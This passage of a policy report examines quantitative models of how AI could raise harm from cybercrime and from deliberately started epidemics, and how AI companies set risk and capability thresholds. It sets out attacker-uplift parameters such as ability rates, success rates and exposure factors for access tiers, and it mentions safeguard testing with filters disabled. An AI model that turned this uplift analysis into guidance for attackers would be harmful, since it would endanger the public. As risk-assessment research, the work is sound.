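With late-2025 AI, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in the amateur invoice fraud. Which of the four factors mattered most varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. The simulated experts argued that more attempts would raise the risk of arrest and require more equipment. Among the stages of an attack, AI helped most with getting into a network, running malicious code there and causing the final damage. The results showed no consistent difference between how much AI helped amateurs and how much it helped professionals.

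Expected harm fell in the remaining two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. This was partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to mislead or slow down such attackers. It was also an effect of the method, because the experts' ranges were often narrower than the baseline ranges. The baseline above, for example, has a best guess of 10 and an average of 23. If a simulated expert raises the best guess to 12 but gives a range of only 5 to 19, the average falls to 12, so expected harm nearly halves even though the expert expects AI to help the attacker. These two results are therefore poor evidence that AI hinders skilled attackers.

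The human answers also had problems. One expert gave a figure one-third of the baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline, and another gave identical answers for easy and hard tasks. Barrett and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but hope that publishing them will show experts where they disagree.

The results for "current" AI are also out of date. Anterola and colleagues report that leading systems solved about 93% of Cybench by July 2026, close to the hypothetical system that solves all of it. The human experts disagreed most about quantities at that level, so the model's estimates are least certain for the kind of AI that attackers can now use.

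### What cybercrime already costs

The nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime. An estimate of AI's effect on the whole requires a worldwide baseline, and published figures run from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. Some come from security companies, which get publicity from large numbers. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, reviewed 27 estimates and then built their own from three parts:

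- about $200 billion in losses to individuals, from an American survey;
- about $200 billion in losses and repair costs for businesses, from a British government survey;
- about $100 billion in spending on defence.

The total is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The paper elsewhere gives a range of $200 billion to $550 billion, so the interval's exact ends don't mean much. Both surveys were scaled up to the whole world by economic output, which assumes that people in Nigeria or Indonesia lose the same share of their income as Americans do.

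The definition includes online fraud as well as hacking, partly because criminals often use stolen data to commit fraud. It leaves out lost business, damaged reputations and stolen trade secrets, which are harder to measure. Surveys are still a better basis than crime reports because many victims never report, so the $16.6 billion in losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2024 is best read as a lower bound.

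Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that AI would add $100 billion a year in harm if it increased cybercrime by 20%, $10 billion if it increased it by 2%, and $1 billion if it increased it by 0.2%. Estimates of the total harm from cybercrime are uncertain by a factor of ten, so nobody could directly observe an extra $1 billion, and even an extra $100 billion might go undetected. The harm from a particular model will therefore have to be calculated, even after it has occurred.

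### The $67.9 billion estimate

Anterola and colleagues made such a calculation in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They divided the $500 billion among ten types of attack and estimated how much harm Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it through Anthropic's servers. For each type, the added harm is

added harm = q × N₀ × P × h

where N₀ is the baseline number of attempts, q the extra attempts as a share of that number, P the success rate of the extra attempts and h the harm per success. For example, they assume 80 million phishing attempts a year to take over people's accounts. AI adds 20%, or 16 million, of which 12% succeed at a cost of $10,000 each. That comes to $19.2 billion.

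| Type of attack | Baseline harm | Harm per success | Extra attempts | Success rate, baseline → extra attempts | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for accounts | $80 billion | $10,000 | 20% | 10% → 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | $40 billion | $20,000 | 15% | 10% → 12% | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | $85 billion | $250,000 | 15% | 17% → 20% | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware, small firms | $55 billion | $550,000 | 10% | 20% → 30% | $8.25 billion |
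| Ransomware, large firms | $100 billion | $4 million | 10% | 50% → 60% | $12.0 billion |
| Data theft, large firms | $50 billion | $4 million | 10% | 50% → 60% | $6.0 billion |
| Unknown flaws in well-defended systems | $25 billion | $50 million | 5% | 20% → 1% | $0.06 billion |
| Attacks through suppliers | $35 billion | $500 million | 5% | 10% → 1% | $0.18 billion |
| Critical infrastructure | $18 billion | $3 billion | 2% | 10% → 0.2% | $0.01 billion |
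| National-scale compromise | $12 billion | $10 billion | 2% | 10% → 0.1% | Under $0.01 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | | | | $67.9 billion |

The first four types, which need the least skill, account for $49.65 billion, or 73% of the added harm. Success rates fall in the last four rows because Anterola and colleagues expect AI to attract less skilled attackers, most of whom would fail.

The total depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply each type of harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access and 2 for a model that anyone can download. The factor for screened customers ranges from 0.001 for the least skilled attackers to 0.09 for state hackers, who can more easily pose as legitimate users. The screened-customer factor combines how many attackers get access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how fast they can work and how often they escape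 detection, plus an allowance for leaks. The table shows the results for the middle and both ends of the baseline's interval.

| Who can use the model | Baseline $100 billion | Baseline $500 billion | Baseline $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by download | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through the company | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
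| Screened customers | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Company staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a company would have to cut exposure to 1 ÷ 67.9, or about 1.5% of what public access allows. Safeguards that prevented 98% of the harm would fall slightly short, leaving about $1.4 billion. The exposure target ranges from 7.4% if baseline cybercrime costs $100 billion a year to 0.7% if it costs $1 trillion.

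### Testing the inputs

Anterola and colleagues say they chose the figures in the ten rows so that the baseline would add up to $500 billion. The rows are therefore not independent evidence, and the large share of low-skill attacks is a modelling choice.

Some rows look wrong. The baseline implies six successful attacks on critical infrastructure a year at $3 billion each, plus slightly more than one national-scale compromise a year at $10 billion. NotPetya cost about $10 billion, and events of that size don't happen every year. The rows also don't match what Lukosiute and colleagues measured. Their $500 billion figure leaves out lost business, which would probably be most of the harm from a power cut, and includes $100 billion of defence spending, which isn't damage from successful attacks. Removing that spending would reduce the added harm from $67.9 billion to about $54 billion.

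The added harm stays between about $49 billion and $99 billion however one divides the $410 billion in the first six rows among the six common types of attack. Each dollar of baseline phishing produces 24 cents of added harm, and each dollar of ransomware against large firms produces 12 cents. The other four types fall between these two or match the lower one.

The guesses about extra attempts, 10% to 20% in those six rows, matter more, and Anterola and colleagues cite no measurements for them. The model's test results matter surprisingly little, because its success rate on the cyber range The Last Ones enters only two rows, which together contribute $18 billion. They calculate that a model that never completed the range would still add about $49.9 billion.

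The success rate is doubtful even in those two rows. The cyber range gives 60%, but multiplying stage probabilities from Barrett and colleagues gives 8.4%. Anterola and colleagues call this sevenfold gap an open question. They note that the stage figures describe ransomware against small firms, where the hardest stages differ from those on the range. They use the 60% figure; using 8.4% instead would lower the total to about $52 billion.

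A larger omission, in the opposite direction, lowers the estimate. The calculation applies AI's higher success rates only to the extra attempts, as if existing criminals would keep working without AI. If their attempts in the first six rows also succeeded at the higher rates, that would add $96.5 billion, for a total of about $164 billion. Anterola and colleagues also note that attackers who automate everything could make far more attempts than a percentage of today's number suggests.

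None of these figures has a proper uncertainty range. Anterola and colleagues postponed the Monte Carlo step, so the $67.9 billion is the product of one guess for each factor.

### What defenders gain

The estimate counts only what attackers gain from AI. Defenders can use AI too, and it already filters a good deal of fraudulent email. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their figure is gross, meaning it does not subtract what defenders gain. They say this omission matters most for low-skill attacks, where they think AI defences are most mature, but they cite no measurement of this.

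They reply by subtracting part of the low-skill harm. The total would fall to $43.1 billion if defenders cancelled half of that harm. Cancelling all of it would still leave about $18.25 billion from the more skilled attacks, far above $1 billion.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that AI defences would only cancel attacks that AI added, when they could also stop attacks that happen today. If they cut existing cybercrime by about 14%, they would prevent as much harm as the model adds, and a larger cut would reduce harm overall. Lukosiute and colleagues also think the net effect could be beneficial, but say it needs more research. Barrett and colleagues, who left out new defences as well, expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders would.

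Restricting access has a similar complication. Screening keeps out criminals, but it may also keep out the small firms and hospitals that most need help with defence. The exposure factors include only the harm that screening prevents, so they omit any harm from leaving these organisations without that help.

The factors have no source. Anterola and colleagues describe them as targets for auditors to check, not as measurements of real safeguards. Under the central estimate, screened access adds $0.32 billion a year, below the $1 billion line, but it would be above the line if its true exposure were a little over three times as high. The claim that screened access is safe enough is unproven because nobody has published the data that would settle it, such as how often a criminal with false documents passes a company's checks.

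### A yearly total and a single incident

SB 53's $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident, while Anterola and colleagues estimate a yearly total, so they say they use the threshold only as an order-of-magnitude reference. They don't claim that any one attack would reach the threshold.

The same inputs can be used to estimate roughly how often AI adds an incident costing more than $1 billion. Only two rows, critical infrastructure and national-scale compromise, have an average harm above that amount. In these rows AI adds 1.2 × 0.002 + 0.24 × 0.001 successful attacks a year, or about one every 380 years. Some attacks through suppliers could also exceed $1 billion, since their average harm is $500 million and AI adds about one success every three years. The inputs therefore give $67.9 billion a year in total harm but very few additional billion-dollar incidents. The success rates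 in these two rows are guesses, so the incident estimate is no more reliable than the yearly total, but it shows that a large yearly total does not imply frequent catastrophes.

Models of one particular kind of large attack are better suited to that question. One example is *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a July 2026 report by John Halstead and Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). A worm is a malicious program that spreads from computer to computer by itself, as NotPetya did. Halstead and Righetti estimate how many groups could build one, how many of those would want to, and how much damage would follow. Willingness is therefore a separate quantity in their model, whereas the ten-row table includes it in the number of attempts. The main obstacle they identify is finding flaws in widely used software that let a worm spread without any action by the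 victim. In their main scenario, AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to overcome this obstacle.

Another GovAI report, by Matthew van der Merwe, considers the American power grid. According to the summary on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, a catastrophic attack would mean a blackout for around 100 million people lasting about a week. That is about 10,000 times the disruption caused by any recorded cyberattack on a grid. A model that multiplies the present number of attacks by 1.02 is of little use for assessing an event so far outside the record.

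### The conclusion that survives

Anterola and colleagues make only one strong claim, that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add more than $1 billion a year in gross harm, whether cybercrime now costs $100 billion or $1 trillion. For this claim to be wrong at the central baseline, the added harm would have to be 68 times smaller, which would mean that AI increased common attacks by 0.15% to 0.3% rather than 10% to 20%. That seems too low, given how many criminals already use AI.

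The result is robust largely because the threshold is so low. Almost any widely used model could add $1 billion to a year's cybercrime losses. Even a model that fails every test on the cyber range would be too dangerous for public access by this standard, so the dollar figure can't be used to tell an unusually dangerous model from an ordinary one. Anterola and colleagues therefore base their proposed trigger for safeguards on whether a model completes the cyber range, and say that this trigger would stand even if the dollar estimates changed.

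## Estimating deaths from an AI-assisted epidemic

Nobody is known to have caused an epidemic by deliberately releasing an engineered virus, so models of such an attack have even less data than models of cybercrime and must rely on indirect evidence and judgement. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), from GovAI, is one of the few public attempts to model this risk. It estimates the expected yearly deaths from epidemics deliberately started by one person or a group of up to five, and how AI help could change that number.

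An epidemic here means more than 10,000 deaths within three years. Righetti chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to help them. The estimate leaves out states, larger organisations such as Aum Shinrikyo, accidents, and diseases like anthrax that don't spread from person to person, so it is best read as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

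### Six quantities

The model is the usual product of attempts, success rate and harm, split into smaller pieces:

expected deaths per year = people × ability × chance of not being stopped × intent × chance of spread × deaths per epidemic

"People" are those with the education and money to try. "Ability" is the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, and "intent" is the share who would spend at least a month trying in a given year. These values differ between three groups, but the chance that a released virus spreads (about 20%) and the deaths if it does (about 2.5 million) are the same for all three. The arrows in the table show what changes if AI passes two capability levels, and the last row is the product of the rows above it.

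| | People with PhDs in laboratory biology | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Ability | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Chance of not being stopped | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Intent, per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Yearly chance of a release | 0.60% → 1.2% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.03% → 1.0% |

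Without AI help, the last row adds up to about 0.8% a year. A fifth of that is 0.16%, close to the 0.15% that Righetti reports for the yearly chance of an epidemic. With AI help, the row adds up to 5.7%, and a fifth of that is 1.1%, compared with the reported 1.0%. Biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI help and a fifth with it.

### The evidence behind each number

The best evidence is for the number of people. Righetti estimates it from American degree statistics, removing people who couldn't afford the equipment and scaling the result up to the world.

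Ability is much more disputed. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought even a biology PhD would struggle outside their own specialism, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources. An earlier panel of 12 experts had put the chance of success at 0% to 5% for novices and 55% to 75% for highly skilled people. A calculation from survey answers gave about 1% for graduates and 11% for PhDs. A rough check against error rates in other technical work, such as surgery, gave 0.02% and 13%.

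Much of the estimate depends on how long attackers keep trying. Righetti looked at how long terrorists had spent on past plots and, as a sanity check, at how long people keep up diets and gym memberships. Of the attackers who put in a month, perhaps 32% would still be trying after three months and 8% after a year. Most of the graduates who could succeed today are among the few who would keep going for a year or more. To change the total much, AI would have to speed up beginners enough that they succeed before giving up.

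To estimate the chance that an attacker would be stopped, Righetti used a database of 581 attempts by terrorists to get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 45% succeeded, but only 10 of the 48 attempts by individuals seeking biological agents did. Other comparisons included plots against American presidents, 6% of which injured or killed the target, and sophisticated robberies, 78% of which succeeded. The summary tables label the estimate as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but the calculation uses it as the share who succeed.

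The value for graduates is also inconsistent, at 26% in the detailed tables, 33% in the summary and 50% in the main text. The reason given for 50% is that anyone capable enough to succeed in the laboratory is probably better than average at the rest. Using 50% for everyone without a biology PhD would leave the yearly chance of an epidemic without AI almost unchanged at 0.19%, but would raise the chance with AI to about 2%.

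Intent has the weakest evidence. Righetti counts about two cases in 30 years of people with science degrees who might have tried to start an epidemic if they could, or 0.01 per million people per year. Plots to kill American presidents are about ten times as common. Some survey answers were as high as 100 per million, but Righetti suspects those respondents misread the question. Some attempts also go unrecorded. The United States has had about eight public cases involving the poison ricin this century, but some experts felt strongly that the true number is more than ten a year.

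An appendix gives a figure for intent of one person in a billion per year, about one-thirtieth of the rate the model uses for graduates. If everyone without a biology PhD had that rate, and AI still doubled it, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise only from 0.12% to about 0.3%.

The 20% chance of spread comes from multiplying three judgements (40%, 50% and 80%) and rounding up from 16%. It relies heavily on private conversations, and Righetti sensibly withholds much of the reasoning because it could help an attacker, so readers can't check the number. The death toll is easier to check because data on natural epidemics are plentiful, although an attacker might choose a virus that is easy to make over one that is especially deadly.

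### What the AI scenario assumes

To reach the laboratory level of ability, AI would have to raise by ten percentage points, for example from 1% to 11%, the share of science and engineering graduates in a randomised trial who can make a virus as complex as influenza within three months. The Active Site trial found no increase close to that size. For the planning level, attack plans by AI-assisted graduates would have to average 7 out of 9 from a panel of judges. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in a 2023 study by RAND, an American research organisation.

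The planning level doesn't change any number in the table. Righetti expects AI to help attackers avoid being stopped, but also expects those who get that far to be less exceptional than before, and assumes the two effects roughly cancel.

The laboratory trial would directly justify only one change in the table, the rise in graduates' ability. That change alone raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.16% to 0.47%, about a third of the total increase. Assuming that AI also helps biology PhDs and people without science degrees brings the chance to 0.69%. The remaining rise, to 1.1%, comes from assuming that twice as many people without a biology PhD would try once they knew AI could help. This is plausible, since people are more likely to attempt something that might work, but nobody has measured it. Three of the model's reviewers considered or discussed raising the estimate of how many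 people would try, and at least one decided that doing so was too speculative.

Ability and intent also reinforce each other. In Righetti's simulations, raising only graduates' ability, to 10%, leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising only their intent, to one per million, leaves them below 33,000. Raising both pushes them above 100,000.

### The results and their intervals

Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters to give their own estimates. The table gives the central figures, with 90% intervals in brackets.

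| | Without AI help | With AI past both levels |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti, yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Reviewers, yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Righetti, deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Reviewers, deaths per year | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

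A yearly chance of 0.15% means an average of one epidemic about every 670 years, and 1.0% means one every 100 years. Valuing each life at $8.75 million, Righetti puts the 12,000 extra deaths a year at about $100 billion and concludes that the increase would meet OpenAI's definition of "severe harm".

A further scenario also assumes that AI helps identify a virus that is likely to spread. The yearly chance rises only a little more, to 1.3%, but deaths rise to 52,000 a year, mainly because Righetti assumes 10 million deaths per epidemic instead of 2.5 million. One reviewer objected that a vaccine could come faster if scientists knew the virus's genetic sequence from the start.

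The reviewers' agreement with Righetti is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had read a draft containing the estimates and the reasons for them. Their individual answers also varied much more than one would guess from the medians. On some quantities, one reviewer's whole range lay above another's. Reviewers also disagreed about whether technical education makes people more or less likely to become terrorists. One said the method could compound errors and added, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

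### Why 0.15% of 2.5 million is not 2,000

Multiplying the yearly chance of an epidemic (0.15%) by the deaths it would cause (2.5 million) gives 3,750 deaths a year, nearly twice the reported figure of 2,000. They differ because the reported figure is a median and 2.5 million is roughly a mean.

Righetti represents an epidemic's death toll with a skewed curve that has a 90% interval of 100,000 to 10 million. If the curve is lognormal, meaning the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, its median is 1 million. Rare, enormous epidemics pull its mean up to about 2.7 million. The 0.15% is also a median, so multiplying it by 2.5 million mixes a median with a mean. Multiplying the medians gives 0.15% × 1 million = 1,500, reasonably close to 2,000.

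Expected harm is usually defined as a mean, however. The yearly chance has a skewed range too, with a mean of about 0.35%. Multiplying that by 2.7 million deaths gives over 9,000 deaths a year, and the same calculation for the AI scenario gives about 70,000. Both are more than four times the model's headline figures. These means are much less stable than the medians because they depend on how likely the worst epidemics are. Most of the sources Righetti compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers that to between 400,000 and 1.1 million.

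Intent and the death toll cause most of the uncertainty in the results. For biology PhDs, they account for about three-quarters of it on a logarithmic scale. The top of the interval is 100 times the bottom for each of these two quantities, ten times for ability and for the number of people, four times for the chance of spread, and 2.5 times for the chance of not being stopped. A perfect laboratory trial would not measure intent or the death toll, so most of the interval would remain.

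### A survey whose conditions AI has begun to meet

A larger group gave estimates in 2025 without seeing Righetti's. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Their estimates include laboratory accidents and attacks by larger groups, but the minimum death toll is ten times that in Righetti's model.

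The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. They then considered 13 things AI might be able to do by early 2026, and some of these raised the median to about 1.5%. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalists gave similar estimates.

Most participants expected AI to take until after 2030 to match that team. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had already matched the team by April 2025. The institute thought AI had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues considered those questions too easy to tell leading models apart. They reported that the best models scored about 52% on a version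 of the virology test where experts score about 22%.

Other conditions concern what people can do with AI's help, such as AI enabling 10% or 50% of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The Active Site trial provides no evidence that AI had reached the 10% level by mid-2025.

AI's early pass on the virology test is stronger evidence that experts underestimated its progress on tests than that they underestimated the danger. It doesn't establish that the experts now put the risk at 1.5%. An expert who didn't expect AI to pass until the 2030s may have been imagining a system that was also much better at everything else. After the Active Site trial, when AI had already passed the test, a different panel convened by the same institute gave a human-caused outbreak in 2028 a median probability of only 0.2%.

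The surveyed experts also estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk. The median forecast was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. It fell to 0.4% if the leading models were also required to stay closed and resist attempts to get around their safeguards, and if companies that sell synthetic DNA were legally required to screen customers and orders. These measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The lower forecast depends on all of them working at once, and a single capable open-weight model would break one of its conditions.

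*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports an earlier tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts disagreed more. They forecast the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2030. After discussing the question, superforecasters gave a median of 0.25% and experts 1.22%, about five times as high. For 2100 the medians were 4% and 10.25%.

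### Too thin for a limit

Anterola and colleagues knew of Righetti's work when they tried in 2026 to derive a common danger limit for AI companies. They set a figure for cyberattacks but declined to set one for biological weapons because they found the evidence "too thin to support a quantitative floor". A floor here is a minimum standard, a level of risk at which every company would have to add safeguards.

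Deaths from an AI-assisted epidemic are hard to estimate, mainly because there have been effectively no sophisticated modern attacks, so nobody can measure how often such attacks occur, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. A poor estimate of ransomware losses will eventually conflict with insurance claims, but an estimate of epidemic deaths could be wrong by a factor of a hundred for decades without anyone finding out. Careful interviews with experts can make the estimates more consistent and attach intervals to them, but can't test them against events.

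They also found no biological equivalent of a cyber range. A suitable test would need to be hard enough to challenge the best models, accepted across the industry and relevant to the whole attack chain. The closest candidates were Anthropic's trials of expert help, which outsiders can't repeat. The measured advantage rose from 1.82 times with Claude Opus 4 to 1.97 times with Claude Opus 4.5, but Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The samples were small and no confidence intervals were published, so these changes may be noise.

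Because this evidence is missing, the risk could be overestimated or underestimated. Big gains on written tests hardly matter if the physical and practical barriers remain. But Anterola and colleagues point to laboratory automation and specialised design tools that are already weakening those barriers, and to stages where an attacker could choose between several routes.

They still propose a limit based on this kind of modelling. It would apply if a simulation using experts' estimates showed that AI raised the success rate by more than an agreed factor, such as two, and that most of the help came at the hardest stages. They decline to set the limit because nobody has yet collected those estimates in a form that several companies would accept.

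### The older dispute over bioterrorism

Risk analysts had much the same argument two decades ago. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which used a long chain of probabilities to rank dangerous agents. A US National Academies committee reviewed the assessment in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008) and advised against using it for decisions until the department had fixed the assessment's faults.

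The committee objected mainly that the department had assigned probabilities to terrorists' choices much as an engineer does to a valve failure, even though terrorists can adapt to defenses. A terrorist who learns that a country has stockpiled a vaccine against one disease, for example, can prepare a different one. The committee also thought the method was more complicated than the evidence justified, which made its results hard to check.

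Barry Ezell and colleagues replied to this objection in 2010 that no single method was likely to be enough to assess terrorism risk, but that probabilities were still useful alongside other tools. Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox argued in 2011 that assessments using such probabilities can mislead, because the chance of an attack depends on what the attacker knows, which the analyst usually doesn't know. Righetti's advice, based on this literature, is to keep models simple, explain the threat in words as well as numbers, and consult experts who disagree.

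The six-quantity model follows that advice, and anyone can change its inputs in an online version. The model only partly addresses the committee's central objection. Righetti sets intent higher when success becomes more likely, which is one way attackers respond to circumstances. But the model doesn't account for attackers switching methods when defences improve, or governments reacting after a failed attempt.

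Past forecasts in this field are not encouraging either. In a 2005 survey for US Senator Richard Lugar, experts estimated a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Insurgents in Iraq set off truck bombs carrying chlorine in 2007, so whether such an attack occurred depends on whether those bombs count. Righetti also notes that two analysts of nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, used similar models and reached very different conclusions.

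### Is a wide estimate better than none?

Publishing a number is useful because it makes disagreements specific. If one expert says lone attackers are a serious threat and another calls the idea speculative, it's hard to tell whether they disagree about ability, intent or how viruses spread. With the model, a critic can accept the figure for how many people are able to attack, replace the figure for intent, and see how the estimated deaths change.

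Sceptics can reply that people will repeat the estimate without its range. A politician who hears "14,000 deaths a year" may not hear that the range runs from 1,200 to 305,000, or that much of the increase depends on an assumption about intent. Peppin and colleagues think a confident answer requires both a sound account of how AI could increase the risk and a robust way to test it. The model doesn't meet that standard because it provides an account without testing it.

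Publicity could also attract attackers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this danger in publishing their finding that AI helps novices with biology problems, but they argue that hiding the evidence would leave governments unprepared. The same argument applies to risk estimates, though it is stronger for estimates that readers can check than for the parts of Righetti's model that have to stay private.

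Whether a wide estimate is useful depends on the decision. Righetti values the added harm from AI at $10 billion to $1 trillion a year, so a safeguard that halved it would be worth between $5 billion and $500 billion a year. A safeguard that costs $1 billion is worth having even at the bottom of that range, but whether one that costs $100 billion is worth having depends on where in the range the true value lies.

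A limit for AI companies is harder to set, because an auditor has to decide whether a particular AI model exceeds it. An estimate that could be ten times too high or too low isn't precise enough for that decision, so Anterola and colleagues were right not to set a limit. Righetti's model can still be used to argue for cheap precautions.

Righetti expects intent to be the hardest of the six quantities to estimate, and thinks government agencies are better placed than outside researchers to try, because police don't always make foiled plots public.

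## How severity estimates are used to decide what is acceptable

Before releasing a model, a company has to decide how much added danger it will accept. It can set a risk threshold, which is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, it might require that a release not raise the yearly chance of an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths by more than 0.1 percentage points. Or it can set a capability threshold, which is a level of AI ability at which it must add safeguards or stop. The threshold might be met if a trial shows that the model raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus by three percentage points.

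The risk threshold describes what people care about, but nobody can measure it directly. The central estimates in Righetti's model imply that AI past both capability levels would add about 0.85 points, well over the limit in the example. But the intervals are so wide that a critic could defend a figure below that limit. A company could learn from a large enough trial whether it had crossed the capability threshold, but not why three points is the right place to stop.

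*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but much harder to evaluate reliably. Older industries already use risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's yearly risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

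If a company sets a numerical risk limit in advance, its managers can less easily look at an estimate and then decide that it is acceptable. A limit also helps them spend safety money where it reduces the most risk, without committing them to safeguards that may turn out to be wrong. But estimates of AI risk are poor, and a company that exceeds its limit may find it easier to revise its estimate down than to reduce the risk. Someone also has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits and the cost of safeguards. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to do this.

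They therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use these to help choose capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. US nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to work out which safety measures are adequate.

### From a risk limit to a capability limit

Righetti's model can connect the two example thresholds. In that model, each extra percentage point of ability among graduates adds about 0.03 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. A risk limit of 0.1 percentage points therefore corresponds to a capability limit of about three percentage points.

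That conversion depends heavily on how many graduates would try. Righetti's appendix includes a lower figure for intent, about one-thirtieth of the model's rate, which would put the capability limit at about 97 points. The same risk limit would then require no safeguards until nearly every graduate could make a virus.

A trial able to detect even a three-point rise, from 1% to 4%, would be expensive. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the trial would need more than 400 people in each group, over five times as many as Active Site had. This is a good reason to follow Koessler and colleagues in letting risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. The conversion is still worth doing because it shows which assumption the capability limit depends on.

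### What the company frameworks state

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define these thresholds by capability, by estimated risk or in other ways, and most of the frameworks that followed used capabilities.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. It is therefore very unlikely that any of them had fully stated its tolerance as a maximum probability of a specified amount of harm.

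The standard was demanding, and Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, not conduct. But companies also have little to copy from each other on analysing and evaluating risk. A company that matched the best score any company earned on each criterion would get only 39% in this area, compared with 75% for governance.

Some of the frameworks have changed since, and the table gives recent wording from four companies. OpenAI (2026) said in May that its 2025 framework was still the foundation of its approach, and Anthropic (2026) in December still listed its July version as current. The OpenAI row draws on *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Anthropic row on the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the last row on Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

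| Framework | Harm to prevent | Link between the model and the harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | "High" ability could amplify existing routes to this harm; "Critical" ability could open new ones |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Harm at "severe scale" | The model helps attackers enough to add expected harm at that scale |
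| Anthropic, July 2026 | The most severe harms, such as existential threats | Users should not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm |
| Meta, version 2 | For cyberattacks, large-scale casualties or significant financial loss | The model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario that leads there |

None of these statements includes a probability. DeepMind's is closest in form to a risk threshold, because it refers to expected harm.

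Anthropic's wording is also a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. It lists its own plans separately, and for its own models it publishes reports that explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic describes these reports as quantifying risk, but the headline rating for misalignment in August 2026 was given in words. It rose from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Readers can't tell from those words whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

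A company can also change a threshold's severity and capability requirements in opposite directions. In February 2026, Anthropic's upper tier for chemical and biological weapons covered models that could "significantly help" skilled teams cause damage far beyond COVID-19's. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic later conceded that, read literally, many models already gave significant help. The current version lowers the required damage to a level comparable to COVID-19's but raises the required capability, since the model must now be able to replace scarce experts, of whom there may be only hundreds.

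### Meta's approach of starting from outcomes

Meta begins with the catastrophes it wants to prevent because it expects these to change less than the abilities of AI models. Its staff and outside experts then work out scenarios that could lead to each catastrophe, the abilities a model would need in each scenario, and tests for those abilities.

One catastrophe Meta considers is a model finding and exploiting serious unknown flaws in popular software, causing large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. In its scenario for this catastrophe, the model finds flaws that would take a team of human experts at least a month to find, and does so in much less time or for much less money. If tests indicate that a model could substantially contribute to this, Meta rates it "high" and releases it only with safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

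A catastrophe has to meet four criteria to be on the list. It must:

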